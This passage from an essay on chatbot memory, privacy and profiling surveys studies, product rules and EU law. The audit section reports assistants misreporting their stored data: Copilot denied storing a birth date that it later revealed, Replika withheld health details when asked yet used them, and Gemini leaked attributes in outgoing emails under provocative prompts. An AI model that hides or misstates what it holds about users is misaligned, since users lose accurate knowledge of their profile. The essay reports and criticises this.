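Only two students switched off memory, and neither was clear about what that would do. Most of the others kept it on because it made the chatbot easier to use or improved its answers. One student planned to opt out of training, then read the description copied from ChatGPT's settings and decided to stay in. A company writes its own notices and usually wants the data, so the wording can favour the choice the company prefers.

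For a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), the same researchers surveyed the students at least a week before and after the sessions. Seven said that taking part had made them think more about privacy or take more care. Two found the repeated pop-ups tedious at times.

Three students expressed distrust of chatbot companies in the first survey and four did in the second, which is no evidence of a general loss of trust. The warnings might have alarmed the four, who had not expressed distrust the first time, but the three who had did not express it again.

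In the first survey, one student described telling ChatGPT about fears and insecurities that would be hard to share even with a close friend. The panel would have flagged these messages only if they included a name or another identifying detail. Extending the warnings to health and feelings would cover what people most want to protect, but it would also interrupt them when they are most likely to close the window.

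### Rewording the question

Attribution Shield, a tool proposed in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, predicts what note ChatGPT might make from a message, alerts the user if the note would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, if a user types that they really need to quit smoking cannabis, the tool would suggest asking for strategies for quitting cannabis.

The researchers tested the rewordings on about 36 messages. They asked GPT-4o which version of each message revealed less about the user, and it picked the reworded one in 94 or 100 per cent of cases, depending on how they had prepared the rewording model. Two of the researchers judged the same messages with similar results, and found that the answers to the reworded messages were still useful about nine times out of ten.

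The privacy result is unsurprising, since the tool is built to remove the personal part of a message and the test only checked whether it did. No users tried the tool. Some might welcome its suggestions, while others might take an alert to mean that they should not have raised the subject.

The tool could also alert people too often. In 12,784 of the 22,971 messages in the donated conversations, GPT-4o found personal details to reword even though ChatGPT had saved nothing from those messages. If the tool reacted to all of them, it would interrupt people with a false warning on more than half of their messages.

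People who accept a rewording get an answer, but the company still has the message in its logs, and anyone reading it could guess why a person wants to know how to quit cannabis. Some questions depend on personal details. In one of the paper's examples, a woman worried about diabetes gave her age, weight, symptoms and a high blood sugar result. Without those details, ChatGPT could give her only general information about the disease.

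### Showing users the assistant's guesses

The dashboard by Chen and colleagues appears next to the conversation and shows what the probes currently indicate about the user's age, gender, education and social class, with a confidence percentage for each. The user can correct an entry and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people, almost all of them students or researchers, tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, its entries for age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Garg's work suggests that the entries may only reflect clues in the user's wording, but wrong entries often coincided with wrong answers from the chatbot. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses.

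Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average. But five described the experience as uncomfortable, and seven were concerned about their privacy, including three who worried about targeted advertising. One participant said that if such a profile was always there, they would rather see it and be able to adjust it. Hiding the dashboard would have spared people some discomfort, but the chatbot would still have treated the man as a woman, and he would not have known why.

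The dashboard also exposed unequal treatment. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and was sad that the best setting did not match who she was. Another participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, but when he changed his social class to low, the chatbot planned only eight days. Some people reasonably trusted the chatbot less after such findings.

This test reveals little about chilling effects, since few people are afraid to ask about party clothes. But one participant said the dashboard made them analyse how they were speaking. Someone asking about debt or drinking might watch their profile change and start choosing words to improve it. That would fit Penney's theory that people who feel watched try to appear acceptable.

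A dashboard like this is also harder to provide than a warning panel. Chen and colleagues could build theirs because they had access to the internal state of an open model. Only the company could build one for a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, and it would have to choose which of many possible guesses to show. Showing people a guess about their sexual orientation that the assistant never uses could frighten them for no benefit.

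### What EU law requires companies to tell users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, including to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Article 13 requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them why it uses the data, on what legal basis, who receives the data, how long the company will keep it and what rights they have. Article 14 sets similar duties for data that a company gets from elsewhere. The explanation must be in clear and plain language, but a company can put most of it in a privacy policy. The Conversation cites a finding that people spend an average of 13 seconds reading a website's terms of service before agreeing.

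Neither article clearly requires a company to volunteer what it has inferred about a particular user. Inferences fit both articles poorly because the company produces them itself. A general statement that the company uses chats to personalise answers might meet its duty to explain its purposes. It must explain more if it makes fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An assistant's choice of which restaurants to suggest would rarely count as such a decision.

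If a company justifies its profiling by its own "legitimate interests", the GDPR gives people a right to object and requires the company to draw their attention to that right separately from other information. Users then learn that they can object to the profiling, not just that a profile exists.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, including stored inferences as well as what they typed. The donors in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used this right to obtain their records. In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that personal data can include opinions and assessments. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, lists inferred data as data people can request.

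Users in the EU have a right to request their memory entries directly from OpenAI, even if its standard download leaves them out. The company normally has a month to respond. This right covers a saved note that a user likes Nirvana, even if the user never said so. In principle, it also covers a profile that an assistant writes in the background, including parts that the app does not display.

It is much less clear whether Article 15 covers guesses that exist only in a model's internal state while it writes an answer. There may be no readable record to copy, and the company might have to build something like Chen and colleagues' dashboard to learn what the guess was. A user could then receive a copy of everything stored about them and still not know why the assistant recommended dresses.

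The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required providers to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers must give users this information by the first interaction, but it does not have to mention memory or profiles.

Article 50 also requires organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines both in terms of biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The rule could therefore cover an assistant that inferred sadness from a user's voice, but it would not cover one that inferred it from typed messages.

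## Limiting what an assistant infers, keeps and mentions

A company has less to tell its users if its assistant holds less information about them. It can limit what the assistant infers, stores, uses or mentions, but users may find it hard to tell which of these limits the company has applied. If an assistant never mentions a user's divorce, it may not have inferred it, may have discarded the information, or may be using it to shape every answer without saying so.

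### Four kinds of restraint

Limiting inference means drawing only the conclusions about a user that the task needs. If someone writes that they have slept badly since their manager let them go, an assistant can hardly help without understanding that they lost their job, but it doesn't need to estimate their savings or their risk of depression. Limits on inference are harder to check than limits on what an assistant keeps or mentions, because such guesses may exist only in the model's internal state.

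Not storing a fact means using what the user said in the current conversation without saving it to memory, although the chat itself may stay in the company's logs. Not using a fact means keeping it but preventing it from affecting an answer. Not mentioning a fact means it may affect the answer, but the assistant does not refer to it.

An assistant that infers or stores less has a smaller profile of the user. One that stores a fact without using it still holds the fact, but gives the same answer as it would without it. Not mentioning a fact does not shrink the profile or stop the fact from affecting the answer. For example, OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet when it writes a web search. The fact then affects which restaurants the user sees, even if the answer never mentions it. Guo, He and Quan (2026) argue in *Before Bringing It Up* that "implicit use is still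 use," and that an assistant should not treat a ban on raising a subject as permission to use it covertly.

### A chatbot that quoted its users

Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, tested the effect of mentioning on its own. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people, mostly young adults, spent a few minutes telling a chatbot about their dental flossing. One version quoted their earlier answers (for example, "Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'"), another paraphrased them, and a third referred to the earlier conversation only in general terms. The researchers stored the answers in all three groups, with consent from everyone at the start.

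| Final week | Quoting, compared with general references | Paraphrasing, compared with general references |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot seemed engaged | More | More |
| Chatbot seemed intelligent | More | More |
| Worry that it collected too much personal information | More | No significant difference |
| Five other privacy questions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Wish to keep using it | No significant difference | No significant difference |
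| Length of answers | No difference found | No difference found |

The recording was the same for everyone, so any extra worry must have come from how the chatbot referred to it. This is close to the test needed to assess the distress account of harm.

The evidence that quoting affects worry is weak, however. Even if quoting had no effect, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one significant difference across six independent questions (1 − 0.95⁶). Responses to the other privacy questions differed in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but average concern stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every group. Flossing is also not a very sensitive subject. One person first reacted to a reminder with "they record everything", then thought that it was only dental hygiene.

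The answers were equally long, so their length gives no sign that quoting made people hold back. But length is a crude measure, because people can leave out the embarrassing part and still write just as much. One participant considered lying about how rarely they flossed.

The researchers also interviewed 15 participants. One preferred to be quoted because a paraphrase would have suggested that the chatbot was processing their words rather than just storing them. People who object mainly to inference may therefore find a polite paraphrase more intrusive than a direct quotation.

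After seeing all three versions, every interviewee ranked the one with general references last. Ten preferred paraphrasing and five preferred quoting. Some who had used the version with general references felt that their answers didn't matter, or kept their sentences simple because they doubted the chatbot would understand. A chatbot that doesn't mention what users told it before can thus make them say less for a reason unrelated to privacy.

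### When to bring something up

Guo and colleagues' interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters show how an accurate memory can still be unwelcome. Two days after one user had been in a low mood, their companion asked "are you okay?" while they were happily singing karaoke. Another user asked for something iced and got a reminder not to have cold drinks. But users also complained when an assistant ignored what they had told it, and one had to supply the same instructions and materials again.

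The researchers turned these complaints into a prompt called Reconsider. For each remembered fact, it instructs a model to check:

- whether the fact is still true and concerns the right person
- whether the user permits this use
- whether using it would improve the answer
- whether there is a reason to use it now
- how much the fact really supports.

The model then ignores the fact, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks permission to mention it. A question such as "may I bring up your miscarriage?" reveals the fact before the user can answer, so the prompt tells the model to ask without revealing the content.

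In one test, a user who had lost sleep over an exam wrote that it had gone well and asked for help planning a relaxing evening. Without the prompt, the model suggested putting the sleeplessness and the fear of failing aside, which brought both up again. With the prompt, it mentioned only that some tension could now ease. In another test, a user wrote that they were sleeping badly and that "that thing" was frustrating them. The assistant's history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Without the prompt, the model named both and asked which one the user meant. With the prompt, it named neither, so the user had to explain again.

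Two AI models compared 400 pairs of answers, and preferred Reconsider by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. These margins overstate what the memory rules contribute, because the other answers came from a much shorter prompt with less general advice on conversation. When the researchers later compared Reconsider with a prompt that had the same general advice but no memory rules, using two of the answering models, the margins for those models fell from about 20 points to 6 and 8. No users judged the answers, so nobody knows whether people would notice the difference.

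Reconsider is also only an instruction, so the model still receives the whole history, including the facts it should ignore. To guarantee that the model doesn't use a fact, a company would have to remove it from the history first.

### Keeping memory to a project

Another way to limit use is to confine a memory to the work it came from. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, watched 20 people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, then interviewed them. Fourteen had saved memories to review. Some valued memory that helped them continue a software project but were less comfortable with ChatGPT carrying personal information into unrelated chats. One wanted it to remember code and otherwise "to feel like a machine". Another was happy for the company to collect information if that improved the answers. The study therefore supports offering project-only memory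 as a choice, but it doesn't show that most people want it.

OpenAI already describes a project-only setting in its guidance for healthcare and other regulated workplaces. Chats in a project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats cannot draw on the project. This separates a person's medical questions from their recipes but does not delete either.

An experiment by Entezami and Endres suggests why it matters when an assistant uses personal details without mentioning them. They had ChatGPT and DeepSeek generate 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. When the sites listed skills, those for older men tended to include woodworking and home repair, while those for older women included knitting. DeepSeek's online shops for women averaged 172 lines of JavaScript, compared with 234 for men, but had more HTML. The amount of code in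 ChatGPT's shops did not differ significantly by gender.

The request included the name and age, so the experiment tested the use of these details rather than memory of them. In the interviews, 13 of the 20 participants reported personalisation. All 13 described the content, and nobody mentioned design or code. Users are unlikely to object to an assumption about their gender if it appears only in a file they never open.

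### Keeping a subject out of memory

People often need to tell an assistant something they don't want it to keep. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 such incidents from 146 people for *What should AI forget?*. Some had needed advice that depended on private details, and others had typed more than they meant to while distressed or short of sleep. The researchers sorted the information into 15 categories. Privacy law already singles out several of these, such as health and political beliefs, but not negative self-image or conflicts with friends. Context also mattered. A user might not mind an assistant remembering that they work in technology, but might object to it remembering that they are job-hunting while still employed.

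The researchers recruited only people who had already had this wish, so the survey cannot show how common it is. But it shows that temporary chats are not enough, because people often want something forgotten only after they have typed it.

To fix this, Xu and colleagues built Fence, a filter that users set up once. It protects all 15 categories except any the user deselects. When a message falls into a protected category, the assistant can still use it to answer, but the conversation stays out of memory and disappears from the chat history after 24 hours unless the user changes this. Fifteen people tried Fence and an ordinary memory page, and rated Fence easier to use, clearer and more trustworthy. They had all wanted an assistant not to keep something before, and each session lasted about an hour, so the ratings may not reflect how people would feel after a month of Fence flagging messages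 by mistake.

Fence has to infer more in order to store less, because it can't keep health out of memory without first recognising that a message is about health. A model on the researchers' own machine makes this check, but the message still goes to Google's Gemini for an answer. Xu and colleagues deliberately left staff access, training and data breaches out of their design, so the filter controls what the assistant brings into later chats but not everything the provider might keep.

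### What the companies' rules cover

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. In one example, a user writes that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". Claude may make this fairly sensitive inference and decide whether to mention it, provided that it is neither paternalistic nor dishonest. But the stress is evident from the current message, so the example is less helpful for deciding whether to raise something the user wrote weeks ago.

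Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. This is a drawback for people worried about being watched, because they cannot tell in advance what Claude will bring up. Anthropic's default of leaving sensitive subjects out of Claude's memory notes is more definite.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. An assistant can hardly do that without inferring more about its users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding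 of what people want.

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to safeguarding people's privacy and said that personalisation could not override the Spec's more important principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. One hard case would be whether to mention a user's old illness when it is slightly relevant to a new question.

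OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if users share it. It is more cautious with institutions. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the improved memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells staff not to enter protected health information while using the feature, because the contract covering such data excludes it. Personal accounts have no equivalent default, even for a patient asking about the same illness.

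OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats, and Claude has a similar incognito mode. Xu and colleagues note that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can also switch off memory or delete what the assistant has kept. None of these controls limits what an assistant infers within a chat.

OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that people can only learn how well the models follow it by using them.

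### What assistants kept in an audit

The audit by Jarin and colleagues predates the new Spec, so it tests the products rather than OpenAI's latest rules. From ordinary chats in which users didn't ask it to remember anything, ChatGPT kept 81 per cent of the invented users' 83 attributes and 91 per cent of those about health. Copilot kept 40 per cent of the attributes, Gemini 34 per cent and Claude 31 per cent.

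Claude's low figure fits Anthropic's cautious default, but Claude still kept every financial attribute. It also kept more when the researchers pasted in text containing words such as "remember". It kept half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from the pasted text, compared with none from ordinary chats. A user who pastes in an old email and asks for a summary could therefore add to their profile by accident.

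The audit also shows that when an assistant doesn't disclose a fact, users can't conclude that it hasn't stored it. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for the user's birth date, it replied that it had not stored one, but it revealed the date in response to a different kind of request. Replika, a companion app, did not reveal health details when asked about them directly, yet included them in its answers to tasks where they were relevant. The direct questions may have failed to retrieve the facts, but a user who asked them would still have come away with a false idea of their profile.

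An assistant can also reveal to other people facts that it does not mention to the user. In a test with Gemini, which could send email, 71 per cent of the attributes appeared in at least one message to an outside recipient, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. The researchers used prompts designed to provoke such leaks, so the figure does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Gemini could not have leaked a fact from its memory if it had never stored that fact.

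### The concealment objection

The harm of perceived surveillance seems to involve more than users' belief that they are being watched. If it were only that belief, deceiving users would be a remedy. A company could reduce the harm by never mentioning what it keeps, as the flossing experiment suggests. The chatbot that made only general references stored as much as the one that quoted people, but on one question it worried them less. A false promise to forget might work even better. In the 2025 experiment by Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, people were more comfortable discussing loneliness with a chatbot that promised to forget, although the researchers were logging their words.

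If distress is the only harm, whether hiding a record is worse than disclosing it depends on how many users discover it and how much the discovery upsets them. Someone who holds this view can argue that concealment seldom lasts, and that a hidden record may cause more distress on discovery than an open one ever would. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *AI Never Forgets* were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it remembered. But suppose, with invented figures, that honest reminders cause one unit of distress a month, or 24 over two years, and that discovering a hidden record causes 30 units. If half of users discover the record in that time, concealment causes an expected 15 units of distress, which is less than honesty causes, and the total would be lower still if the company hid its records better.

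A more convincing reply is that deceiving people can be wrong even when it spares them distress. A doctor who lies about a diagnosis may leave a patient happier and still wrong them. The distress account defines the harm but doesn't establish what a company may do to reduce it. Calo also distinguishes the feeling of being watched from the use of information against someone, so a hidden record could still cause the second kind of harm if someone later used it that way. Under this distinction, though, a hidden record that nobody uses causes no harm, and many people would object to that record too.

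The dependence account explains their objection. A false promise leaves the company with the same power over the user but removes the user's reason to resist it, since someone who believes a chat is gone will not ask the company to delete it. On this account, concealment makes the harm worse, whatever the user feels.

Counting unasked questions does not solve the problem by itself, because people who believe a false promise of privacy may ask more. Silence sometimes protects people. A parent in a custody dispute, for example, has good reason to keep their drinking out of a chat that a court could order the company to hand over. If a false promise persuades them to describe it, they lose a protection they would have wanted. The account should therefore count only the silences that people would regret if they knew the facts.

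None of this requires an assistant to recite everything it remembers. A friend who knows about someone's insomnia isn't being deceitful by not bringing it up at dinner. Similarly, an assistant can tactfully leave a fact unmentioned if a user who asks or opens the settings gets a true and complete account. ChatGPT's memory summary does not meet that standard, because it can leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. Copilot's reply about the birth date did not meet it either.

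### What restraint costs

Anthropic's constitution says an unhelpful answer is never automatically a safe one, and limits on what an assistant infers, keeps and mentions can make its answers less helpful. A person with diabetes who asks for meal ideas every week would have to mention the condition each time if the assistant didn't remember it. Someone who found it hard to write about a miscarriage once may not want to do so again, and might leave it out of a question where it matters. Each repetition also puts another copy of the fact in the company's logs, so keeping it out of memory may not reduce how often the company records it.

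Keeping less information can also weaken safety monitoring. Sleeplessness mentioned in one chat and hopelessness in another may be much more worrying together than either is alone, but an assistant that keeps nothing between chats cannot connect them. OpenAI makes a safety exception when memory is off, which preserves some of the benefit but means that switching off memory does not end all use of past context. A company that dropped this exception could make users a simpler promise but might miss some people in danger. It is hard to say which matters more without figures on how often the exception helps someone.

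### Insomnia and a recipe

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that they have slept badly since losing their job, and gets some advice. In April they ask for a tiramisu recipe for that evening. Tiramisu contains coffee, so their poor sleep is slightly relevant.

| What the assistant does | Actual profiling | What the user believes | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the fact and mentions it in April | Keeps health and employment details and uses them | Learns in April that the assistant remembers | Suggests decaffeinated coffee, along with a reminder of the lost job |
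| Stores it silently | Keeps the same details and may use them | May wrongly think the assistant has forgotten | May suggest decaffeinated coffee without explaining why |
| Stores it and gives notice in March | Keeps the same details unless the user deletes them | Knows about the record from the start | Can make the same suggestion if the user keeps the note |
| Does not store it | Keeps nothing in memory, though the chat may remain in the logs | May still suspect a record unless the assistant or provider explains | Gives an ordinary recipe, and needs the story again if the user returns to the subject |

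An assistant that stores information silently has as large a profile of the user as if it had mentioned the job in April. If only the user's belief counted, this would look as good as not storing the information, provided that the user never found out. The assistant might also use the profile badly. Someone who has lost a job isn't necessarily short of money, and if the assistant swapped the mascarpone for something cheaper without saying so, the user would have no chance to correct it.

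The checks that Guo and colleagues propose count against mentioning the insomnia here. By April the user may be sleeping well in a new job, and a request for dessert is a poor reason to bring up the old job. The assistant could also provide the same benefit without a profile by telling everyone who asks for tiramisu in the evening that decaffeinated coffee works too.

Not storing the fact is the best choice for the recipe, and it has almost no drawback. The drawback would be greater if the user came back in April still unable to sleep, because the assistant could not compare the new problem with the old one or avoid repeating advice that had failed. The assistant could ask in March whether the user wants it to remember the problem for next time. Asking might unsettle someone awake at three in the morning, but it would be truthful, and they could say no. If they did, the assistant should explain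 that the chat will stay in their history until they delete it.
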